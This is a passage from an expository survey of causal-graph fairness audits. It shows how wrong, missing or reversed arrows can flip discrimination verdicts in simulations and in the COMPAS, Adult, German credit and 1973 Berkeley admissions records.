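This is 0 if the graphs all include the arrow or all omit it, and 1 if exactly half of them include it. Averaging it over every arrow that appears in any of the graphs gives the collection a score between 0 and 1.

Valério and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, assigning each a protected attribute A by coin toss. High values of two features, X₁ and X₂, make a favourable outcome more likely. They trained three standard kinds of classifier on 800 of these people, using the features but not A, and audited them on the other 200. The table shows the percentage of unfavourable predictions that became favourable when A changed from 0 to 1, with the interval in brackets.

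| Constraint on the graphs | Number of graphs | Gradient boosting | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 21.0 (0–67.8) | 20.5 (0–60.0) | 22.1 (0–70.0) |
| A comes before both features | 109 | 59.5 (50.3–71.2) | 57.9 (50.0–66.7) | 57.7 (50.0–73.3) |
| A comes first, then X₁, then X₂ | 100 | 58.8 (50.0–70.4) | 57.6 (50.0–62.6) | 56.5 (46.6–69.0) |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.3 (0–4.8) | 0.4 (0–6.7) | 0.8 (0–14.5) |
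| No arrow from A to X₂ | 100 | 18.7 (0–64.4) | 18.4 (0–59.2) | 18.3 (0–60.3) |

A was set by a coin toss, which neither feature could have influenced, so it is correct to require A to come before the features. With that constraint alone, 58 to 60% of the unfavourable predictions switched. The classifiers do not take A as an input, so A affects their predictions only through the features.

The percentages may describe only a few people. When A changed from 1 to 0 under the same constraint, at most 10% of the favourable predictions became unfavourable. This lopsided result could arise if few people received an unfavourable prediction to begin with, because even a few switches would then be a large share of that group.

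With no constraint, the average rate was about 21%, but this average mixes two groups of graphs and describes nearly none of them well. In about a third of the 327 graphs, A affects X₁, and the rate is near 60%. In the rest, X₁ affects A, so changing A almost never changes a prediction. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, 2026) instead calculates bounds across equivalent graphs, using an algorithm that avoids listing them all, so that auditors can guard against the worst case. On these data, a worst-case audit would report a rate of 60% or more even without any constraints.

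### A false constraint with a narrow interval

When Valério and colleagues banned the arrow from A to X₁, the switch rate fell below 1% for all three classifiers. The intervals were narrow for gradient boosting and logistic regression, but the random forest's reached 14.5%. They describe this result as confident evidence of no discrimination.

But the ban was false. Only one pattern fits the numbers of graphs and their entropies: the algorithm found a chain linking A to X₁ and X₁ to X₂ in 91 of the 100 samples, and linked all three variables to each other in the other nine. So it linked A and X₁ in every sample. A was set by a coin toss, which nothing can influence, so the arrow must run from A to X₁.

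The ban could not remove the association between A and X₁ from the data, so the algorithm accounted for it with an arrow from X₁ to A instead. This was possible because the researchers had dropped the requirement that A come first. Of the 327 graphs in the unconstrained run, the ban eliminated the 118 in which A affects X₁ and kept the 209 in which X₁ affects A. In 200 of those 209, A affects nothing. The features then count as non-descendants of A, so any classifier that uses only them passes, as the employer's hiring rule did.

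An auditor who had also required A to come first would have ruled out the reversed arrow. The algorithm then could not have linked A and X₁ directly, and the auditor might have noticed that the graphs fitted the records badly.

The ban on the arrow from A to X₂ was probably harmless. The algorithm found no such arrow in 91 of the 100 samples, although it could have missed a weak one with only 800 people. The results were almost as uncertain as with no constraints, probably because, without the requirement that A come first, the graphs again disagreed about the direction of the arrow between A and X₁.

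The method's uncertainty measures barely signaled the false ban. For logistic regression, a person's score varied less from graph to graph under the ban than under any other constraint, with an average variance of 0.0001, compared with 0.0006 when A came first. The entropy of the arrows among A and its descendants was also lower, at 0.26 compared with 0.37. Both measures capture how much the graphs differ, and here nearly all of them shared the same mistake. The entropy of the whole collection did rise, from 0.37 to 0.54, but an auditor could recognize that as a bad sign only by comparing it with the correctly constrained run.

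### The same audit on court and census records

Valério and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, where the true graph is unknown. They kept only black and white defendants, trained classifiers to predict reoffending without using race, and audited them on 1,230 people. In the constrained run, race, age and sex could affect criminal history and the current charge, but could not be affected by them. Of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend, between 27% and 42%, depending on the classifier, would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been black. Of the black defendants predicted to reoffend, between 28% and 39% would have been predicted not to if they had been white.

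The intervals were very narrow. For gradient boosting, the first of these rates was 28.8% at both ends of the interval, even though the collection contained 352 graphs. But the researchers had also forbidden any arrows among race, age and sex, so none of the graphs allows race and age to be connected. Researchers disagree about whether race and age are connected in the COMPAS records. If they are, all 352 graphs share an error that the interval can't reflect.

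Valério and colleagues also used the Adult records to test for bias against women in classifiers that did not use sex as an input. Without constraints on the causal graph, the audit suggested no discrimination, though with great uncertainty. When they required age, country of birth, race and sex to come before all other variables, again with no arrows among the four, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. This second run used only ten samples, and its published counts contain an error, since they list 29 distinct classes of equivalent graphs and ten samples can yield at most ten.

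Valério and colleagues suggest that auditors could treat a fall in uncertainty as a sign that the data support a constraint, and a rise as a sign that they don't. Their results give reasons to doubt this rule. In the simulation, the false ban reduced the entropy of the whole collection from 0.77 to 0.54 compared with having no constraints, so an auditor following the rule would have accepted it. In the Adult run, the constraint raised entropy from 0.50 to 0.67, even though much of it is beyond dispute, since nobody's occupation determines their sex. They attribute the rise to the constraint removing unrealistic arrows about which the algorithm had been confident. This is a good explanation, but an auditor who can tell which arrows are unrealistic hardly needs the rule.

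They also note that their results on the two real datasets agree with earlier findings of bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the earlier studies made the same assumptions about race, age and sex.

### Committing to a graph in advance

An institution that can choose its causal graph after seeing the audit results can choose one that makes it look fair. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that institutions publish a graph before they deploy a model and label each path from the protected attribute to the decision as allowed or disallowed. A lender accused of gender discrimination could not defend itself by saying it had used education or postcode unless its published graph already allowed those paths.

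Each decision would come with a signed record containing a digital fingerprint of the graph. The institution would add these records to a log that it could extend but not secretly rewrite. An auditor could then confirm which graph was in force for any decision by checking a few fingerprints, without downloading the whole log.

Kareem and Çeliktaş measure discrimination with a causal harm rate, which they define as the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed and the effect could travel only along disallowed paths. They treat a rate above 0.05 as a failure.

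They tested the measure on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, with some overall proportions matched to figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. In one version of the simulation, being a woman directly lowered an applicant's chance of approval, and a model trained on the data approved 45% of men and 16% of women. Kareem and Çeliktaş audited this model with three graphs:

| Auditor's graph | Causal harm rate |
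|---|---|
| Correct | 0.430 |
| Direct arrow from gender to the decision left out | 0.012 |
| One false arrow added | 0.445 |

When the graph omits the direct arrow, the model easily passes the audit. Its rate of 0.012 matches the one reported for a baseline version with no direct discrimination. Comparing approval rates would have signalled a problem, since men were nearly three times as likely to get a loan.

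A result like this was almost guaranteed, because the direct arrow was the disallowed path, and removing it from the graph left the audit with nothing to measure. The direct arrow is also one of the easier ones to check if the auditor can run the model. If gender is one of the model's inputs, the auditor can change it, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes. If gender isn't an input, it has no direct arrow to the model's decision, regardless of how it affected the loans the model learned from. Running the model can't test arrows outside it, such as one from gender to income.

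Following an idea from Kilbertus and colleagues, Kareem and Çeliktaş also added a hidden confounder to the simulation and gradually strengthened it. Even with the confounder at its strongest, the lower end of the interval for the harm rate was about 0.21, well above the limit for a pass. They take this as evidence that the finding of discrimination is robust, but it is robust only to that kind of confounding, since removing one arrow from the graph reversed it.

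One of their other results is hard to reconcile with their equations. In a version meant to show discrimination through a proxy, the lender penalises applicants over 55, and Kareem and Çeliktaş report a harm rate of 0.386 for gender. Yet their equations draw men's and women's ages from the same distribution:

Age ~ normal with mean 44 and standard deviation 12, limited to 25–65

Changing an applicant's gender therefore doesn't change their age, so discrimination by gender can't pass through age, and the rate along that path should be zero. The penalty also seems to affect too few applicants to produce such a large figure, since only about 15% of applicants drawn from this distribution would be over 55.

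Perhaps the code makes age depend on gender in this version, or the audit changed people's ages directly. Approval fell from the baseline by 4.6 percentage points for women and 1.5 for men, as one would expect if more of the women were over 55. But the test set held only 2,000 people, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. If the printed equations are correct, the audit found a large amount of gender discrimination along a path that doesn't exist. The problem does not affect the test with the missing direct arrow, which used a different version of the simulation.

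They also applied the measure to 1,000 real German loan records, assuming a forbidden direct arrow from sex to the outcome. The harm rate was 0.204, while approval rates differed by only 0.087 between the sexes. They concluded that group rates understate the harm. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the harm rate counts changes in both directions, while opposite changes cancel out in the approval gap. If a change of sex would turn 15% of applicants from rejected to approved and another 5% from approved to rejected, the harm rate would be 0.20, but the approval rate would rise by only 0.10. It is also impossible to check the 0.204 against a true value, as one could in a simulation.

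Committing to a graph in advance would prevent some dishonesty, and publishing it would give outsiders specific arrows to dispute. But the fingerprint only proves that the institution has not changed the graph since publishing it. The institution could have made an honest mistake at the start or left out an inconvenient arrow. It has an incentive to leave one out because auditors will judge it by the graph it writes, and in the simulation a single omission turned a clear failure into a pass.

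Kareem and Çeliktaş recognise that their measure depends on the graph. They asked two experts to independently propose direct causes of the outcome, and report agreement scores of 0.81 on which arrows to include and 0.74 on which arrows to allow. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 no better than chance. The agreement is some evidence that the experts weren't guessing, but they could have learned the same mistaken assumption from the same training. Kareem and Çeliktaş suggest mandatory periodic reviews of the graph as a future safeguard.

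### False arrows and reversed arrows

The false arrow that Kareem and Çeliktaş added barely changed the harm rate, and they conclude that their audit tolerates a few extra arrows. But they tried only one, in a system that already discriminated, so they did not test whether an extra arrow could make a fair system look unfair. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) introduces a way to compute counterfactuals by matching ranks.

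Suppose an auditor wants the male counterpart of a woman whose income is higher than that of 30% of women. The method gives him an income higher than that of 30% of men. It then does the same for the next variable in the graph, such as savings. If the graph has an arrow from income to savings, the method ranks her savings only among women with incomes like hers, and gives him the savings at the same rank among men with incomes like his.

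Fernandes Machado and colleagues simulated two groups to test the effect of wrong arrows in a causal graph. The two features, X₁ and X₂, both lie between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 1 and 2 in group 1. Within each group they are unrelated, so the correct graph has no arrow between them. The researchers computed counterfactuals with this graph, then with a false arrow from X₁ to X₂, and then with one from X₂ to X₁ instead.

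Take someone in group 0 who is exactly in the middle on both features, with X₁ = X₂ = 0.5. A hypothetical scoring model gives this person 62.2%. As a member of group 1 they would have X₁ = X₂ = 1.5, and the model's formula would give

1 / (1 + e^−(1.5 + 1)) ≈ 92.4%

where 1.5 is the average of the two features and the 1 is a bonus for belonging to group 1. The method produced 92.5% with the correct graph, and the counterfactuals with either false arrow were very close to those with the correct one. The same was true across the whole group.

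This is expected when the analyst estimates the strength of each arrow from the data. With the false arrow, the method ranks people's X₂ only among those with a similar X₁, but X₂ has the same distribution whatever X₁ is, so the ranks hardly change. The main drawback is added noise, since each comparison uses fewer people. A missing arrow, however, fixes the influence at zero, and no amount of data can then correct the estimate. Auditors therefore have a reason to include a doubtful arrow rather than leave it out, as long as its direction is clear.

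The direction matters more when the features really are related. In another simulation, Fernandes Machado and colleagues considered a person in group 0 with a score of 18.2%. In group 1, this person would have scored 61.4% if X₁ affects X₂, but 56.3% if X₂ affects X₁. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so an auditor can't tell from the data which figure is right. An auditor checking only for unfairness would find a large disadvantage with either graph. But if the system approved everyone scoring above 60%, their counterpart in group 1 would be approved under the first graph and rejected under the second.

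### Audits without a graph

Given these problems, an auditor might prefer to avoid causal graphs. A common way to do this is to change the protected attribute in each person's record, leave everything else alone, and rerun the model. Fernandes Machado and colleagues call the altered records naive counterfactuals. They compared these with three other kinds of counterfactual on real records, using logistic regression models that did not take the protected attribute as an input. The figures below show how much the average score of the disadvantaged group would change if its members belonged to the other group.

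| Records and predicted outcome | Naive | Optimal transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school: above-median grades, black students | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Adult: income above $50,000, women | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS: reoffending, non-white defendants | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The naive audit gives zero every time, as it would for any model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input. In effect, it assumes a causal graph in which race or sex affects nothing else in the record. In the two-group simulation, the naive method estimated the median person's score in group 1 at 81.8%, about 11 percentage points below the true value, because it ignored the effect of group membership on both features.

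Optimal transport also needs no graph from the auditor. It pairs members of the two groups so that the total difference between paired people is as small as possible, and treats each person's partner as their counterfactual. This too involves a causal assumption, that a person would have had their partner's characteristics if they had belonged to the other group. Fernandes Machado and colleagues note that the method corresponds to a graph in which every variable is connected to every other.

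Optimal transport came closer to the truth in the simulation than the reported comparison suggests. Its score of 90.4% is presented as the result for the person in the middle, who has X₁ = 0.5. But the study's published code, in a chapter called *Wrong Causal Assumptions*, computes that score for a person with X₁ = 0, for whom the true answer is about 90.5%. The simulation is also an easy case, because group membership only adds 1 to each feature.

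Even with a correct graph, an audit's result can depend on the method used. Fairadapt and sequential transport used the same published graph for COMPAS, yet they give different answers on whether non-white defendants would have had lower predicted risks if they had been white. The two methods differ in how they estimate the equations and how they handle categorical variables, such as the type of charge. Since these are real records, the true answer is unknown, and nobody can say which method comes closer to it.

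Many auditors also use plots that work with any model, since they only require running it. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average prediction changes when the analyst sets one input to a series of values for everyone and leaves the other inputs unchanged. If the model doesn't use the protected attribute, the plot for that attribute is flat, so it shows no effect, just as the naive audit does.

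Plots of other inputs can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a lender's score is

Ŷ = 2 × income + savings

and each extra unit of income leads people to save one more unit. The plot for income rises by 2 per unit, because the analyst holds savings still. A person whose income really rose by one unit would gain 3. If being a woman lowers income by one unit and affects nothing else directly, an auditor who reads the effect of lower pay from the plot will put women's loss at 2 when it is 3. The plot is an accurate description of the model. The error comes from treating it as a description of what would happen to people, which requires an assumption about whether income affects savings.

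### How common the errors are

None of these simulations measures how often auditors draw the wrong graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş chose to remove the arrow that mattered most. Their equations for the discriminating lender contain eight arrows among gender, age, debt, credit score and the outcome, and only the direct arrow from gender to the outcome carries the disallowed effect. Leaving out one of the other seven could distort the estimates, but it would not remove the path the audit was meant to detect. An auditor who left out an arrow at random would probably do less damage than their test suggests, but one who left out an arrow because it seemed embarrassing might do just as much.

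The simulations by Valério and colleagues are also an easier test than real data. Their discovery algorithm assumes that there are no hidden confounders and no selection bias, and they wrote equations that satisfy both assumptions. They acknowledge that real data often don't.

The two experts who proposed arrows for Kareem and Çeliktaş sometimes disagreed about whether an arrow belonged in the graph, and each time one of them must have been wrong. This is a little evidence about how often causal graphs contain errors, but it comes from only two people working on one graph, and nobody could check the arrows on which they agreed. A reliable estimate would require many graphs from actual audits and independent evidence about their arrows.

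## Re-analyses of real records: court data and Berkeley admissions

Nobody knows the true causal graph behind the COMPAS, Adult or Berkeley admissions records. When two graphs lead to opposite verdicts on the same people, at least one verdict is wrong, but the records can't show which. Re-analysing the records with different graphs can still show how much a verdict depends on the choice of graph.

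### Four algorithms on the same court records

Binkytė and colleagues ran several causal discovery algorithms on the COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute. They used five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences, and the outcome, which was whether the records show a violent crime in the following two years. What they call discrimination is therefore the effect of race on recorded reoffending, not on the COMPAS score or anyone's decision. Auditors should still care about this effect, because a tool that learns to predict recorded reoffending will tend to reproduce it.

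The only background knowledge they gave the algorithms was an order in time, with race, sex and age first, prior offences second and reoffending last. A variable could affect others at its own stage or a later one, but not at an earlier one. Reoffending therefore couldn't cause prior offences, but the algorithms could draw arrows among race, sex and age in any direction.

Two of the algorithms, PC and FCI, test which variables are statistically independent and build a graph that fits the results. FCI also allows for hidden common causes. GES searches for the graph that fits the data best, with a penalty for complexity. SBCN, designed for studying discrimination, works with categories such as "under 25" or "many prior offences" instead of whole variables.

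PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN found none. Binkytė and colleagues regard a direct effect as always discriminatory, so the choice of algorithm determines whether the most serious kind of discrimination can appear in the results. They point out that the result can also depend on the threshold at which an algorithm accepts a link, which the analyst chooses.

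Race had a positive total effect in all the graphs, meaning that it worked against non-white defendants, but the size ranged from 0.050 to 0.125. The higher figure is the gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two groups' reoffending rates. It is the total effect if race influences both age and sex, because there is then no confounder to adjust for. The lower figure treats age and sex as confounders, so it comes from comparing defendants of the same age and sex. Only FCI's graph allowed both to be confounders. In the PC and GES graphs, arrows from both age and sex into race would have implied different independences from the ones the algorithms had found.

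The indirect effects varied more. Binkytė and colleagues counted a path through age or sex as indirect discrimination but treated any path through prior offences as a legitimate explanation. PC and GES left some arrows without a direction, so the researchers tried each direction the data allowed. Positive figures in the table mean discrimination against non-white defendants.

| Assumed arrows | Indirect discrimination, PC | Indirect discrimination, GES |
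|---|---|---|
| Race affects age and sex | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| Age affects race, race affects sex | −0.064 | 0 |
| Race affects age, sex affects race | −0.018 | −0.018 |

The first two rows differ only in the direction of the arrow between race and age. With PC, reversing it changes the result from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour.

Both graphs are hard to believe, because race doesn't determine anyone's sex and growing older doesn't change anyone's race. A careful analyst would probably reject both before calculating anything. The danger is greater for someone who runs the algorithm with only a time order and accepts whatever it returns, since the output doesn't mark these arrows as absurd.

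The figures for PC are also hard to reconcile. The path through sex alone gives −0.064 and the path through age alone gives −0.018. In a simple additive model, the two paths together would give about −0.08, but the reported figure is +0.096. Binkytė and colleagues describe the reversal as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison changes direction when the analyst divides people into groups. Interactions between the variables might explain it, but some of the change could come from the estimation method rather than the arrow.

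More records would not have shown which way the arrows point. Binkytė and colleagues also simulated 100,000 records from a graph with seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES all found the right links and directed four of them correctly, but they would leave the other three undirected with any number of records. Another algorithm, LiNGAM, can direct every arrow if the relationships are linear and the noise doesn't follow a normal distribution. It recovered the whole graph when the noise was uniform and failed when the noise was normal. The researchers couldn't use LiNGAM on the COMPAS records because they mix numbers with categories.

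### Direct and indirect effects in the Adult records

Binkytė and colleagues repeated the analysis with 32,561 of the Adult records, estimating the effect of being a woman on the chance of earning more than $50,000. The total effect was always to women's disadvantage. With the causal discovery algorithm GES, it was 0.196 if sex affects age and 0.157 if age affects sex, though neither direction is very plausible. Indirect discrimination, here the effect through age or marital status, ranged from −0.003 to 0.184 with two other discovery algorithms, PC and FCI.

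The direct effect was zero in three of the four graphs, because only the SBCN graph had an arrow from sex to income. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) instead uses an assumed graph and attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gap in the Adult records to the direct effect. The direct effect includes every influence that doesn't pass through the mediators in the graph, so a large one doesn't prove that employers paid women less for the same work. It could shrink if the analyst added, say, a detailed record of each person's occupation.

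### Age and race among defendants

The arrow that reversed the COMPAS result connects race and age, and many researchers think there should be no arrow between them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that neither causes the other. Yet the two are associated in the Broward County records, where the median age at assessment is 27 for African-American defendants and 33 for white defendants.

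This matters because younger people are more likely to reoffend. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that ignores race and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Among people who were not rearrested, the rule wrongly flagged African-American defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. Among people who were rearrested, it missed white defendants about 10 points more often. The gaps for COMPAS were larger.

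A simpler example shows how an auditor's verdict depends on their view of the link between race and age. Suppose 60% of black defendants and 40% of white defendants are under 30. A risk score flags 50% of people under 30 and 20% of older people, whatever their race. It therefore flags 38% of black defendants and 32% of white defendants, a gap of 6 points.

An auditor who leaves the link between race and age out of the graph sees no need to compare people of the same age. Comparing the two groups as a whole, the auditor reports that race has an effect of 6 points. But if the same auditor fits the equations and changes each person's race, everyone keeps their age and no flag changes, so the effect is zero. The two calculations would agree if the graph were right, so their disagreement is a warning, but an auditor can see it only by doing both.

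Researchers often leave out the link between age and race or explain it away. Valério and colleagues banned any arrows among race, age and sex in their constrained COMPAS audit, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also assumes there are none. When the causal discovery tool in *D-BIAS* (2022) drew an arrow between age and race, the researchers suspected that the arrow was false and caused by biased sampling.

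If the link between race and age comes from a common cause or from selection, the auditor compares defendants of the same age and finds no effect of race. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) applies this reasoning to a young Muslim defendant whom a court convicts partly because of their age. Religion and age may be correlated, but the defendant would have been just as young with a different religion, so the verdict would have been the same. In the COMPAS records, *Technical Report* (2026) found that race explains more among older defendants than among younger ones, so the size of an age-adjusted effect may also depend on how the auditor weights the age groups.

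Selection is harder to handle than an ordinary common cause because it can also make defendants of the same age differ in unrecorded ways. Suppose the police arrest young black people for minor conduct they overlook in young white people. Black defendants aged 22 would then be less dangerous, on average, than white defendants aged 22. A score that flagged both groups at the same rate would overstate the risk from the black defendants, yet look fair in a comparison of defendants of the same age. Loftus and colleagues warn that when selection and a real effect of race operate together, standard statistical adjustments can't separate them.

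The remaining option is to treat the link as an effect of race, which makes age a mediator and attributes all 6 points to race. Race could affect the age in the records, which is a person's age when the court assessed them, even though being black doesn't make anyone younger. If the police stop black people earlier in life, a black man assessed at 22 might have been assessed at 30 if he were white. He might also never have been arrested, in which case he would have no counterpart in the records. Rudin and colleagues are right about age as a personal trait, but their argument doesn't rule out an effect of race on age at assessment.

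### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim's template, the standard fairness model, doesn't require the analyst to choose a direction for this link. It sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute may affect, and confounders that it doesn't affect. A two-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders stands for an association that arises outside the graph. The analyst also doesn't need to know how the variables within each group affect one another.

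This removes many opportunities for error, but the analyst still has to put each variable in the right group. The model also assumes that no hidden common causes connect the groups, apart from those the two-headed arrow represents. For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. They therefore agree with Rudin and colleagues that race doesn't cause age, but take no position on the social history that links race and age.

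Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, used the model to split the gap between non-white and white defendants into three parts, both for actual reoffending and for the predictions of Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS. The table gives each part in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. Parts with positive values widen the gap.

| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions |
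|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 (± 2.6) | 6.0 (± 3.0) |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5.1 (± 1.2) | 7.7 (± 1.5) |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 (± 1.5) | 3.8 (± 1.6) |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

A hypothetical court accepts differences due to age and sex but no others. Northpointe's predictions fail this standard because the direct and indirect parts of the difference are both clearly above zero. The court would accept the spurious part, which is about as large for the predictions as for actual reoffending.

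This verdict seems to hold whichever side of the dispute over age is right. An auditor who believed that race affects age at assessment would move age's share of the spurious part to the indirect part, which the court does not accept. If age accounted for all of the spurious part, the total effect would rise from about 14 points to about 17.5, and the predictions would fail by more. A hidden common cause is a greater threat to the verdict. For instance, growing up in a poor neighbourhood could be associated with race and also raise the score, and the model would count its influence as an effect of race.

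Rudin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about COMPAS in a response to ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the records. ProPublica had found in 2016 that black defendants received higher scores even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. Its calculation assumed that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Rudin and colleagues estimated the part that depends on age from the lowest scores at each age. By their estimate, the score falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

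A straight line fitted to such a curve can underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. More of these defendants are black, so the calculation may attribute the shortfall to race. The error would be in the equation rather than the graph, since an arrow from age to the score is correct whether the relationship is straight or curved.

After subtracting their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS score, Rudin and colleagues predicted the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Their best method had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

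The improvement looks tiny, but it could reflect a meaningful difference. If the two groups were equally large and differed by a constant amount, with race unrelated to the other inputs, the difference that would produce this improvement is

2 × √(0.520² − 0.506²) ≈ 0.24

By their estimate of the age effect, this is equivalent to making a young defendant about four years younger, so their results may be compatible with the direct effect of 6 points. That effect could arise even if COMPAS does not use race itself. The score draws on 137 questionnaire items, most of which are missing from the public records, and one is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Any effect of race on the score through such answers would appear as a direct effect. Accounting for criminal history also removes the path through prior offences, which is included in the largest part of the gap in the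 table.

A more recent re-analysis, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), also reports racial bias in COMPAS, using three causal methods. Agreement among the methods makes it less likely that one faulty calculation produced the result. It does less to rule out a wrong graph, because methods that adjust for the same variables share any mistake in choosing them.

### Berkeley admissions in 1973

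The university in the earlier examples is a simplified version of the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, Berkeley considered 12,763 applicants for graduate study in 101 departments. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell investigated whether the gap was due to sex discrimination.

When Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within each department, the differences in admission rates mostly disappeared. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. The researchers concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination, and attributed the overall gap to social pressures that had shaped women's choices earlier in life.

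Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
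| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Men's overall admission rate was 15 percentage points higher than women's, yet women had the higher rate in four of the six departments. Over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

Freedman and colleagues then averaged the departments' admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, male and female. The weighted admission rate was 39% for men and 43% for women, which suggests that any bias ran against men. Nearly all of this difference comes from department A, where the admission rate was 20 points higher for women. Multiplied by the department's share of all applicants, that gap contributes 4.1 points, and the weighted gaps in the other five departments almost cancel out.

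### Why compare within departments?

Comparing admission rates within departments measures a causal effect only if the causal graph justifies it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, treats department as a mediator between sex and admission, so the question is about the direct effect of sex. He describes an experiment that would measure it, in which women apply to the departments they prefer but state on the form that they are men. If no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision, comparing men and women within departments measures this effect without an experiment.

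In a slide on his UCLA website, Pearl asks why we should break the admissions figures down by department rather than by some other variable. We can't tell from the data, because almost any variable will change the comparison somewhat. Pearl's procedure uses the causal graph to choose which variables to adjust for, so it can choose the wrong ones if the graph is wrong.

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the Berkeley analysis in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, he constructed an example in which a hidden common cause of department choice and admission, such as the applicant's state of residence, makes the comparison within departments misleading. Technical skill could also influence both which department people choose and whether they get in.

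Suppose half of all men and half of all women are strong at mathematics. All the men apply to engineering. Women face more discouragement, so only the strong ones apply, and the others choose history. The engineering department admits 80% of strong men, 40% of other men and 60% of strong women. It therefore admits 60% of both its male and female applicants. These equal rates make the department look fair, although every woman who applies has a chance of admission 20 percentage points lower than a man of the same ability.

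This is another case of conditioning on a common effect, because sex and skill both affect who applies to engineering. The graph that treats department as a simple mediator leaves out the arrows from skill to department and from skill to admission. An auditor who used this graph would certify the engineering department as fair.

Something similar could have happened in department A at Berkeley, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and if there were no hidden common cause, it would be evidence of discrimination against men. But only 108 women applied, compared with 825 men, and these women may have been unusually well qualified. If so, the department could have treated men and women alike, or even discriminated against women, despite admitting a higher proportion of them.

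### What the Berkeley records can test

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* works out what the admissions records can show under each graph. It assumes that nothing else in the data causes an applicant's sex, that no hidden factor is linked to both sex and the other two variables, and that selection doesn't distort the records. It then considers several definitions of fairness. One requires no arrow from sex to the decision. Another requires that changing an applicant's sex while keeping their department the same would never change the result, and a third requires only that this change would not affect the admission rate.

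If department and admission have no hidden common cause, all these definitions can be tested by checking whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department. A difference larger than chance would produce proves unfairness, but admissions could still be unfair when the rates are equal, because sex could change individual decisions in opposite directions that cancel out.

With a hidden common cause, this test no longer works, because unequal rates could reflect differences in skill. A weaker test remains. With A for sex, D for department and Y for admission, every department d must satisfy

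max_a P(D = d, Y = 1 | A = a) + max_a P(D = d, Y = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

The first term is the proportion of men who applied to the department and were admitted, or the same proportion for women, whichever is larger. The second term is defined the same way for people who applied and were rejected.

The sum can't exceed 1 in a fair system, where sex has no direct influence on the decision. In such a system, each applicant to the university either would or wouldn't get into department d if they applied there, whatever their sex. Because sex is unrelated to the hidden factors, the proportion who would get in is the same for men and women. The first term is at most that proportion, and the second is at most the proportion who wouldn't get in, so together they can't exceed 1.

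Severe discrimination can fail this test. If 90% of men and 90% of women applied to one department, and it admitted all the men and none of the women, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which no fair system could produce, however the hidden factors worked.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* reports that the data from Berkeley's six largest departments pass easily, with no violations in a million simulated draws based on the records. It concludes that fairness can't be decided from these data, and that allowing for selection bias wouldn't change this, because selection only increases the number of possible explanations.

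The departments would have passed the test whatever they had decided on these applications, so the result gives no reassurance about how Berkeley treated women. The largest possible sum was in Department C, which received 12% of the men and 32% of the women who applied to the six departments. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44.

The same paper gives a formula for how large the direct effect in each department could be if everyone applied there. For department A, the formula and the figures above imply that being a woman could lower the chance of admission by up to 84 percentage points or raise it by up to 80. The range is wide because 69% of the men and 94% of the women applied elsewhere, and the records don't show whether department A would have admitted them.

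The 1975 conclusion thus depends on an assumption that can't be checked from the admissions figures. With applicants' grades and test scores, an investigator could compare men and women of similar ability in the same department. This comparison would have exposed the discrimination in the engineering example.

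## Sensitivity analyses: reporting a range instead of one verdict

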